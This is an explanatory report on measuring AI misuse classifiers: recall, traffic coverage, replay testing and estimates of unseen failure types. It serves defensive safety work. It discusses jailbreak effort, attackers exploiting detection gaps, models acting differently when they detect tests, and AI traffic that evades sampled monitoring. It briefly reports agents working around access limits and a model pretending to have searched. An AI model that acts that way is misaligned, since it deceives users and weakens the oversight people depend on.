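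The training process randomly deletes some categories from the policy text. The model has to give the number of the right category if it is still listed, and otherwise detect that nothing on the list fits and propose a name for the missing risk. Augmented Policy Training, described earlier, also deletes categories, but for an unsafe prompt it always keeps at least one category that the prompt violates.

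The model earns 0.5 for correctly judging whether the right category is on the list. It can earn up to 0.5 more by giving the category's number or, if the category is missing, a good name. To score a name, software compares its meaning with several synonyms for the true category, and a name that isn't close enough earns nothing. Yu and colleagues showed experts pairs of names with different scores, and the experts agreed with the ranking more than 80% of the time.

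The main test deleted half of the categories from each taxonomy. The table gives averages over seven test sets, with the range in brackets.

| Model | Noticing that a category is missing, F1 out of 100 | Naming it, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ProGuard-7B | 62 (57–68) | 21 (6–33) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26 (15–43) | 13 (4–36) |
| GPT-4o mini | 43 (32–57) | 2 (0–9) |

The two general models tended to force unsafe content into one of the remaining categories. ProGuard did this much less, but its names for the missing categories were still poor. Yu and colleagues report a 64.8% improvement in describing missing risks, a relative increase from Gemini's score of 13 to ProGuard's 21.

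The missing categories also weren't new to ProGuard. Because the deletions were random, its training included examples from the whole taxonomy, often with the right category in the prompt. Three of the seven test sets use that taxonomy, and the other four cover familiar subjects such as hate and violence. The test measures how well a model detects that a category is missing from a list, which is easier than recognising a harm that nobody has described.

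In practice, far fewer than half of the failures should be unlisted, so a larger share of the model's reports would be wrong. Suppose its precision and recall were both 62% when half of the failures were unlisted. It would wrongly report 38% of the listed failures as unlisted. If the company had 900 listed and 100 unlisted failures a day, and the model recognised all 1,000 as unsafe, it would report 342 listed and 62 unlisted failures, so only 15% of its reports would be right. But a reviewer could read all 404 in a day, so the model would still be useful for finding leads.

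### Letting the model assess its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude records whether the user may have asked for something harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because Claude has already processed the conversation and only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens.

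On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%, so a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms. This makes the method better suited to choosing conversations for review than to blocking answers.

These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any harm that both overlooked. Anthropic's use of self-assessment provides better evidence that it can find unlisted failures. Since June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't identified and helped the company improve its other classifiers.

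If Claude assesses its own conversations and an attacker has fooled it into helping, the same model has to judge whether the conversation was harmful. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. A small moderation model understands less, but the attacker hasn't persuaded it to cooperate.

A partial reply is that answering a request and judging it are different tasks. Orgad and colleagues found that models could still recognise harmful requests after losing weights they needed to write harmful answers. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* argues that detecting misuse is a capability, so developers could use more powerful models to do it. It also reports that frontier models lack "metacognitive coherence", meaning that a model may answer a request that it would itself classify as harmful. Asking for a separate judgement can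 catch such cases.

This reply doesn't help if the model fails to recognise the harm. If training has taught the company's assistant that flattery is good service, the assistant will probably approve of its flattering pitch when it reviews the conversation. Anthropic uses self-assessment as an additional layer, so other safeguards may catch what it misses. O’Shei also expects practical systems to keep independent controls that the model's own reasoning can't override. To look for harms its assistant doesn't recognise, the company could have another developer's model assess a random sample of conversations that the assistant rated harmless. People could then read the ones on which the two models disagree.

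### When a cluster deserves its own category

Most clusters of odd cases shouldn't become categories, because each new category takes work and adds false alarms.

*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) gives a language model an explicit rule for sorting the failures of AI programs. The model has to group failures by their mechanism instead of their topic or wording, and it may create a new group only if no existing one describes the mechanism at the right level of abstraction. This is a sensible start, but a safety team also has to consider how much harm the failures do and whether people can label them consistently.

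The company could create a category when the answer to all of these questions is yes:

- Do reviewers who have seen the full context agree that the cases are failures?
- Would the cases still fall outside every existing definition after a small edit?
- Can two people using a draft definition agree on fresh cases that they didn't use to write it?
- Does the expected harm justify the work and the extra false alarms?

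For the last question, the company can use the priority formula from earlier. If a cluster has 30 cases a month and a severity weight of 5, and a new detector would raise recall from zero to 80%, its priority is 30 × 5 × 0.80 = 120, the same as the severe category in the earlier example. The company should also check how many users the cases come from, because 50 conversations from one person running a script are weak evidence of a wider problem. If the harm is severe enough, one confirmed case can justify a new category.

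Applied to some of the clusters in this section, the rule gives different results:

| Cluster | Assessment | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures | Harmless | Add them as near misses to the detector that flagged them |
| Translations of sexually explicit text | The existing policy covers them | Add examples to the existing detector |
| Attempts to buy ingredients for explosives | A weapons category could cover them | Edit its definition to include purchases |
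| Keyword requests from linked accounts | Harmful only as a group | Create a category that applies to groups of accounts |
| Agents working around limits on access | No category written for chatbots covers them | Create a category if labellers can apply it consistently |

The last row combines two of the four kinds of action that Anthropic described, reaching restricted data and using link shorteners. I combined them because they share a mechanism and separate categories would leave each detector with fewer examples.

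The right level of abstraction also depends on what can be reliably detected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traced that summer's cybersecurity incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both in earlier reports on its models, so it didn't need a new category to explain the incidents. It might still need one for unauthorised access to detect similar incidents, since a labeller can recognise unauthorised access in a transcript more reliably than motivated reasoning.

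If a new category concerns what users may do, the company should also update its rules for them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) states that the company will revise the policy as it learns about unanticipated risks.

Clusters that don't yet qualify belong on a watch list. The company can write a provisional definition for each, use a classifier that reads policy text to apply it to a sample of traffic, and review the results monthly. It should also keep the cases that fit no cluster, because the number of failure types seen only once helps estimate how many remain undiscovered.

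## Measuring coverage of the listed categories

The company in the running example tells its customers that its system covers fraud, malware, harassment and encouragement of self-harm. To check this, it has to measure each detector's recall and how much of the assistant's traffic goes through the detectors.

### Recall in each category

Suppose the company runs its four detectors on 2,000 known violations and gets these made-up results:

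| Category | Violations tested | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |
| Malware | 700 | 21 | 97% |
| Harassment | 250 | 9 | 96% |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 50 | 20 | 60% |
| All | 2,000 | 70 | 96.5% |

The overall figure looks fine, but the company misses two in five cases of encouraging self-harm. Giving each category equal weight lowers the average to 88%, which at least suggests a problem. The problem is harder to see when the list is longer. With thirteen categories at 97% and one at 60%, the equal-weight average is 94%.

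Published comparisons of guard models often lead with an average. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks models by their mean F1 on three public sets of prompts. Each set counts equally, so 450 handwritten prompts that test whether models overreact to alarming words count as much as 5,083 real ones. The comparison also reports recall separately, but not for each kind of harm. It covers only users' prompts, so it doesn't show which models detect harmful answers. Artificial Analysis advises that in high-stakes uses, recall on the harms in a developer's own field matters more than the overall F1. It produced the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose models are among those tested, but describes the analysis as independent.

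### The rule of three

The self-harm result is also imprecise. Catching 30 out of 50 violations is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 45% to 74%. Even a perfect score on a small test shows little. If a detector misses a share m of all violations, the chance that it catches every one of n independent examples is

(1 − m)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a detector misses nothing in n examples, its miss rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A perfect score on 300 examples shows a recall of at least 99%, and showing 99.9% takes a perfect score on about 3,000.

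Each miss makes the requirement stricter because it raises the upper limit on the miss rate, which is about 4.7/n with one miss and 6.3/n with two. Redwood's injury classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries, so its true recall could have been as low as 99.7%.

A company with fourteen categories would need a total of 42,000 examples to show 99.9% recall in each. Each limit would still have a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all fourteen together, the company would need about 5,600 examples per category, or 79,000 in total.

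Real examples are hard to find in those numbers. If 100 in a million conversations encourage self-harm, finding 3,000 cases would take a random sample of about 30 million conversations. The company can't use its own detector to collect them, because violations that the detector misses would never enter the test. It can have a different model score the traffic, have reviewers read a larger share of the conversations that model finds suspicious, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. But if reviewers read only one in 1,000 of the ordinary-looking conversations, each violation they find there stands for 1,000, so a single one that the detector missed can change the estimate strongly.

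Synthetic examples are cheaper, but they may not be independent. Suppose a language model writes 100 versions of each of 30 scenarios. If the detector tends to catch or miss all the versions of a scenario together, the company effectively has closer to 30 examples than 3,000, and a perfect score shows only that recall is at least about 90%.

### Label errors and attackers

The rule of three also assumes that the labels are right. Suppose a sample contains 3,100 violations and labellers recognise 3,000 of them. The detector catches all 3,000, so the company reports a miss rate of at most 0.1%. But the detector learned from the same labellers, and it misses 60 of the 100 violations that they overlooked. It therefore misses 60 of the 3,100 violations, or about 1.9%.

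Harmless examples labelled as violations make a detector look worse than it is. If three of the 3,000 examples are harmless, a perfect detector will appear to miss three violations. A second reviewer can correct this by checking every apparent miss. Violations labelled safe are harder to find because nothing draws attention to them, so the company needs fresh reviewers to reread a sample. In a category where trained people often disagree, as Berlin and Swanda's annotators did about nonviolent crime, the labels are too inconsistent to support a claim of 99.9% recall.

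A miss rate describes violations like those in the sample, but an attacker can look for an unusual violation that the classifier misses and then repeat it. Redwood's contractors, using a tool to help them, needed an average of 26 minutes to fool a classifier that caught 99.9% of ordinary injuries.

Hours of effort are a better measure for this kind of user. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. The company also offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or up to $520 an hour for someone who needs 50 hours.

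The challenge behind these figures tested earlier classifiers, and Anthropic warned that the ones it deployed were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to beat. Other people may also be able to copy a jailbreak in five minutes, even if it took 50 hours to find. Anthropic therefore hired outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks already in circulation.

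The company needs both measures. A miss rate is informative about distressed users who aren't trying to fool anyone, while hours of effort are more informative about people who want malware.

### Coverage maps from self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem with averages. A car can drive a million miles without a crash if nearly all of them are on dry motorways. In coverage-driven verification, engineers list the dimensions that might matter, such as weather, road type and the behaviour of other drivers. They combine these into buckets, such as rain on a rural road, and vary everything else at random. For each bucket, they record how many of the planned tests they have run and how often the car failed.

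The company could do the same for its self-harm detector by crossing the language of a reply with its form. These numbers are also made up:

| Bucket | Tests planned | Tests run | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct encouragement, English | 300 | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| Direct encouragement, Spanish | 300 | 240 | 5 | 2% |
| Fiction, English | 300 | 285 | 14 | 5% |
| Fiction, Spanish | 300 | 12 | 0 | 0% |

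Spanish fiction has the lowest measured miss rate, but it has had only 12 tests, so its true rate could be as high as 22%. The company should run the other 288 tests before it decides which bucket needs work.

Crossing every dimension is impractical. Fourteen categories, ten languages, five forms and four conversation lengths make 2,800 buckets, which would need 840,000 tests at 300 per bucket. If the company crosses only two dimensions at a time, it has 376 buckets, and each test counts towards six of them. The largest crossing, category by language, has 140 buckets, so about 42,000 well-spread tests could fill all 376. Testing only pairs would miss a weakness that appears only in a combination of three dimensions, such as long fictional conversations in Spanish. When the company finds a failure like that, it can add a bucket for it.

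A similar map could describe the behaviour of an AI agent, by crossing the role it plays with what it could gain from misbehaving. For now, the case for using the method on language models rests on an analogy with cars, which is weaker in two places. First, engineers know fairly well which conditions make driving hard, but nobody has an agreed list of dimensions for conversations. Second, attackers search for a detector's weaknesses, whereas driving conditions such as rain aren't chosen to make the car fail. If the detector misses 10% of violations in Spanish fiction, and Spanish fiction is 1% of traffic, the bucket barely affects ordinary users, but an attacker who discovers the gap will write only Spanish fiction. The company can therefore weight the buckets by traffic when it measures its self-harm detector, but it should judge its malware detector by the worst bucket.

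### Replaying real conversations

A coverage map contains only situations that somebody thought of testing, while in real conversations users supply the situations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI can replay real conversations before it releases a model. The researchers pick random points in recent conversations, keep everything up to the user's latest message, and have the new model write the next reply. They search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any important ones to the taxonomy. A grading model then estimates how often each category occurs. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations and compare the predicted and actual rates.

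This measures how often the assistant produces violations, not how many of them a classifier catches. Before launch, the company could also run its detectors on the replayed replies to look for categories they detect poorly.

The main test covered 20 categories of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, though they had updated their method after the model's release. They compared replay with two simpler forecasts. The first used "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave, and was available only for the nine categories of forbidden content. The second assumed that each rate would match the previous model's.

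| Simpler forecast | Categories in which replay did better | p-value for an overall advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |
| Previous model's rate | 11 of 20 | 0.66 |

Six wins out of nine is weak evidence by itself, because replay would win at least six about a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally good. The p-value is lower because it also reflects the size of the differences. Replay had no clear advantage over simply using the previous model's rate as the forecast. Many of the rates had hardly changed, so that forecast was a good one.

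Replay predicted the new model's rate more accurately than the previous model's rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is weak evidence for using replay when a new model behaves differently, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed, and nobody knows before the release which those will be. Replay's predictions of the direction of change are more convincing. Among categories that changed this much over several releases, it correctly predicted whether forbidden content would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for challenging prompts.

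Replay also makes tests harder for a model to detect. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were real or evaluations, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, conventional tests would underestimate its failure rate.

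Individual predictions can still be far off. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. A company that planned its human review around that prediction would have 21 times as many cases as it expected. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, which they expect to be able to fix.

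Agents are harder to replay because their tools read and change things outside the conversation, and an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, a model asked to tell real from imitation picked the imitation as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

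The ChatGPT predictions apply only to the traffic that OpenAI replayed. OpenAI left out business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed their data to be used for improving models. A replay can also miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

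### Traffic that never reaches the classifier

Even an accurate detector can't catch anything in conversations it doesn't screen. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed a large gap of this kind in the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. The filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations instead of only rating fixed answers.

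A flag intended for internal use caused this by switching off both the blocking and the logging, so the unscreened exchanges didn't appear in the records that staff would have reviewed. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, often not very thoroughly, and Anthropic now thinks someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors. Beating the classifiers on every question in the 2025 challenge took at least 33 hours, but a contractor didn't have to beat them because the blocking was off.

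After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to review every message people sent during those months, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. According to The Next Web, they found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

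How reassuring this is depends on Sonnet 5's recall. A useful way to test that would be to hide 300 known harmful transcripts among the real ones. If Sonnet 5 flagged them all, its recall on similar material would be at least 99%. Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges would add little, because even if 3,000 of them contained no misuse, up to about 133,000 harmful ones could remain.

Anthropic also concluded that it probably has other gaps like this one that it doesn't know about. It retroactively raised its risk rating for February 2026 from "very low" to "low" because that month's report hadn't considered the feedback platforms. Contractors on the same platforms had also exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. One of those models, Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks without the biological filters. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects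 to the mistakes and also to how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect.

To measure its traffic coverage, the company should compare the number of replies counted on the assistant's servers with the number of classifier verdicts, separately for each route by which people reach the model. The reply count has to come from a system that no exemption can switch off, such as the one that measures computing use. If both counts came from the classifier's logs, coverage would appear to be 100% however much traffic bypassed the classifier. The company can also send a harmless test phrase through every route each day and check that the classifier flags it.

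Some monitoring covers only a sample of traffic. thezvi describes how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of AI agents. One monitor covers all the extended reasoning from the most common agent tools for most staff, but other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use is sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, an agent that repeated a harmful action 100 times would have only an 18% chance of having any of them sampled. Sampling can estimate how common a problem is without checking all the traffic, but it can't be relied on to catch a single serious action. thezvi adds that no kind of traffic should be completely exempt, because an AI system might learn which traffic isn't monitored.

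Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most advanced models. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### What outside reviewers can check

Anyone can test a classifier that its developer has released for download. Outsiders can also replay public conversations through any model they can access. When Williams and colleagues did this with 100,000 WildChat conversations, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat predictions still identified which of two models would do better in a category 64% of the time. For misaligned behaviour, reviewers without access to a model's private reasoning did somewhat worse, with an average error factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, though the difference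 could be due to chance. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may work less well for other companies' assistants.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because they depended on internal testing software, private evaluation methods, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. Simula notes that this is common among leading developers, and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google in some respects.

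Invited reviewers may not see much more. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future, since Anthropic has announced deeper access for evaluators. Their review covered misalignment but not the biological filters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the whole report, but it hadn't done so when the report came out.

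Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code and had it check a draft of the misalignment section. In 24 minutes, the model found that one part was more reassuring than the full record justified. A reviewer who has only the finished report can't compare it with that record.

Privacy is a real obstacle to sharing conversations, but developers can work around it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot in which research groups at Stanford and Oxford, along with the evaluator METR, studied how people use Claude. To verify a claim of coverage, reviewers would need more specific evidence:

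| Claim | Evidence a reviewer needs | Can an outsider get it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in a category | The written definition, the threshold in use, and test examples that the developer hasn't seen | Partly, if the classifier is public |
| Few false alarms | Verdicts on a random sample of real traffic | No |
| How often violations occur | Recent conversations and the grader's instructions | Roughly, with public conversations |
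| Traffic coverage | Every route and exemption, with reply counts from the servers | No |

Reviewers should write or collect the test examples themselves and keep them secret, so the developer can't train on them. For dangerous subjects, the developer may have to run the test on its own premises. Reviewers should also choose which access routes to test, including staff and contractor accounts. One forbidden request from a contractor's account would have exposed Anthropic's gap at any time in those eleven months.

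## Estimating the failures that testing has not yet found

A company can have high recall and full traffic coverage and still not know how many kinds of failure are missing from its list. It can estimate how common the missing kinds are from the kinds it has seen only once.

Suppose the company collects 2,000 failures from two days of conversations and sorts them into 40 types. Eight types appear once, four appear twice, and the other 28 appear more often. The company wants to know the missing mass, the probability that the next failure belongs to a type it hasn't seen.

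### How common are the unseen types?

Take one failure out of the sample and check whether its type appears among the other 1,999. The type is absent only if that failure was its single example. Repeating this for every failure turns up eight that would have been new, so the estimate is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n = 8 / 2,000 = 0.4%

where f₁ is the number of types seen once and n is the number of failures. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, so statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate.

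Probability theory gives the same result. A type that makes up a share p of all failures appears exactly once in a sample of n with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 failures. The estimate is slightly too high on average because the last failure might have revealed a new type. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, work out the exact bias and use a search algorithm to find estimators with a mean squared error about 20% lower.

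If the company adds all 40 types to its taxonomy, it can expect the taxonomy to cover about 99.6% of failures by frequency. At 1,000 failures a day, about four a day would still be of unseen types. But the remaining 0.4% doesn't measure severity, so unseen types could still cause most of the harm. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose multiplying the share of each poorly covered situation by a severity weight. Developers can choose these weights only for situations they can name, so the method can't account for the severity of failures nobody has imagined.

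The estimate also assumes that each failure in the sample is a random draw from all failures. The company therefore can't rely on its existing detectors to collect them, just as it can't when measuring recall. It should draw conversations at random and have reviewers or a capable model judge whether anything went wrong.

Even with a good sample, the estimate is imprecise because f₁ is only eight. If f₁ varies like an ordinary count of rare events, the missing mass could plausibly be as high as 0.7%. A guarantee that holds regardless of how common each failure type is would be much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses such a guarantee in its mathematical appendix, and for 2,000 failures its formula allows an error of about 11 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing that error to one point would take about 257,000 failures.

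The estimate is less reliable for smaller samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers one question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which appear once, so the estimated missing mass is 3/15, or 20%. This is close to the true 21%, but one more or one fewer meaning seen once would have moved the estimate by nearly seven points. The paper proposes pulling the estimate towards 50% when much of the sample consists of types seen once. For the company's 2,000 failures, this correction would raise the estimate only from 0.40% to about 0.42%.

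### How many unseen types are there?

The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound on the total number of types:

types ≥ types seen + f₁² / (2f₂) = 40 + 8² / (2 × 4) = 48

where f₂ is the number of types seen twice. The full formula multiplies the second term by (n − 1)/n, which makes almost no difference here.

To see why this works, suppose that all the rare types are equally common, and that each appears λ times in an average sample of this size. The chances that such a type appears zero times, once and twice are about

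e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ) / 2.

If f₁ failure types appeared exactly once in testing and f₂ appeared exactly twice, then f₁²/(2f₂) estimates how many types never appeared. This assumes that all rare types are equally likely to appear. If some are rarer than others, the true number of unseen types is higher, so the formula gives a lower bound.

The number of types is much less certain than the missing mass. If two of the types seen twice had appeared only once, the company would have f₁ = 10 and f₂ = 2. The missing mass would rise only to 0.5%, but the estimated minimum number of types would rise from 48 to 65. The estimated minimum can also exceed the true number. The company should therefore base decisions on the missing mass and take 48 only as a sign that the list is probably incomplete.

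### Lessons from software testing

Software testers have the same problem when they run a fuzzer, a program that feeds many generated inputs to other software. If a fuzzer runs for a week without causing a crash, the software may still have a bug. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes treating each path an input takes through the software as a species and using ecologists' methods for estimating unseen species.

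In one test, a fuzzer called AFL ran on a library that processes images:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The estimates correctly showed that the search was slowing down. AFL itself shows only the number of paths and the time since the last new one. That time was 18 minutes at the halfway point and 31 seconds at the end, which would suggest that the search was speeding up. The estimates also bounded the risk of a crash, because an input that caused the first crash would count as a new species.

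Böhme's figures also show how far off an estimate of the total can be. The 12-hour estimate implies about 6,370 paths in all, almost 1,000 more than the 5,408 estimated after a week. The 24-hour estimate implies about 5,200, which is fewer than the 5,392 AFL had actually found by the end of that week.

One likely reason is that AFL doesn't sample at random. It builds new inputs from old ones that reached new paths, so one discovery makes related ones more likely. This also made the method underestimate how much of the library's code AFL would reach. Ten minutes into the run, it predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but AFL reached 83.3%. The 2018 paper *Assurances in Software Testing* suggests measuring this kind of bias by comparing predictions with results during a test. The company could do this by estimating the missing mass from the first 1,000 failures and counting how many of the next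 1,000 belong to new types.

Checking an estimate of the total is harder because nobody knows the true number of reachable paths in a large program. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) plan to generate artificial programs for which this number is known. For real programs, they plan to group the results into intervals of different lengths, such as 15 minutes and an hour, because a reliable estimate shouldn't depend much on the interval length.

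### From defects to users

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same fraction to people using software before its release, with each user's encounter with a defect as a draw. They divide the number of defects encountered once by the total number of encounters, and use the result as an upper bound on the probability that a user will encounter a defect that testing missed. The bound tends to be too high because every defect seen once counts as a sign of unseen ones, including fairly common defects that happened to appear only once.

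The bound holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the average bound was 29.3% and the average true value was 27.7%, but the bound was at or above the true value in only 53% of individual samples. A company that wants the bound to hold for a particular release has to add a margin to it.

The method needs records of actual encounters, such as automatic crash reports. Most people never report a defect, so a public bug list might contain one report for a defect that thousands of people have encountered. The method also assumes that encounters are independent and that the software stays the same. Fixing a crash on the sign-in screen, for example, can expose users to defects they couldn't reach before, so the company has to collect new data.

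It's also easy to misread the percentage as a share of conversations. In the simulation, every draw is an encounter with some defect, but most conversations with an assistant contain no failure. The company's 0.4% means that one failure in 250 is of an unseen type. Since the 2,000 failures came from two million conversations, about four conversations per million would contain such a failure.

### Forecasting rare failures in a known category

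The company can't use Good-Turing estimates to predict how bad failures will get within a category it already knows, such as help with making a chemical weapon. The assistant may pass every test and still fail once it has answered millions of requests.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should change a developer's estimate of the failure rate. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05% and the assistant passes all 520 prompts, the odds of the higher rate fall only to 77% of what they were. If the two possible rates are 1 in 100,000 and half that, the odds fall only to about 61% of what they were, even after 100,000 prompts without a failure.

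Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each request by estimating the probability p that it produces a harmful answer, even if the answer is usually safe. They convert p to a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

and take the ten highest scores in the test. On this scale, the highest scores often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of requests.

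For example, suppose that one test request in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. The exponent of ten has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If the line continues, it shrinks by the same factor at each further step:

| How rare the request is | Chance that it produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
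| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

A test of 1,000 requests would probably produce no harmful answers, but among 100,000 requests the company should expect one that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts. An attacker who found that request could send it repeatedly until it did.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Such forecasts can help determine whether a risk is closer to one in a million or one in 100, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for setting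 a precise limit.

Jones and colleagues took the test requests and the later ones from the same source, and didn't study what happens when the two differ. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can then be much too low. If one request in 1,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 100 will usually contain none, so the line describes only the ordinary requests, but 10,000 requests in deployment will contain about ten. For all eleven language models they tested on real prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, the method also underestimated the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word.

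Schwarzer and Niekum tried to make forecasts more accurate by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, used the test set to forecast risk in the deployment, and fine-tuned the model to reduce the forecast's error. This training could also reduce the error by making the model more dangerous. In one experiment without a safeguard against this, the highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. Their main method therefore ignores any part of the training signal that would raise a risk score.

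In the password experiment, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. Both made leaks far less likely. On toxic prompts, a gentler version that changed the model very little reduced the error by a factor of 3.2.

This training needs examples of the dangerous kind of request in the simulated deployment. It helps a developer who knows about several kinds of attack but can include only a few prompts in each later test. It can't prepare the forecast for a kind of attack missing from the simulation. Schwarzer and Niekum tested only kinds of attack they had used in training.

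### Does finding and fixing failures ever finish?

The company might hope that if it keeps finding and fixing failures, it will eventually run out of them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that this happens under certain conditions. There must be a finite number of possible attacks, every unfixed attack must have at least some minimum chance of discovery in each round, every discovery must lead to a working fix, and later updates must never undo a fix. If there are N attacks and the minimum chance is ε, the probability that any remain after t rounds is at most

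N(1 − ε)ᵗ

Finding every attack can take a long time. If there are 1,000 attacks and each has a 1% chance of being found in a round, this bound guarantees a 95% chance of finding them all only after about 990 rounds, or 19 years at one round a week.

A fix is certain to come eventually even if the chance of discovery shrinks over time, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. Let q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on be the minimum chance of finding and fixing a particular attack in each round, given that it has survived so far. The fix is certain if the sum of these chances grows without limit.

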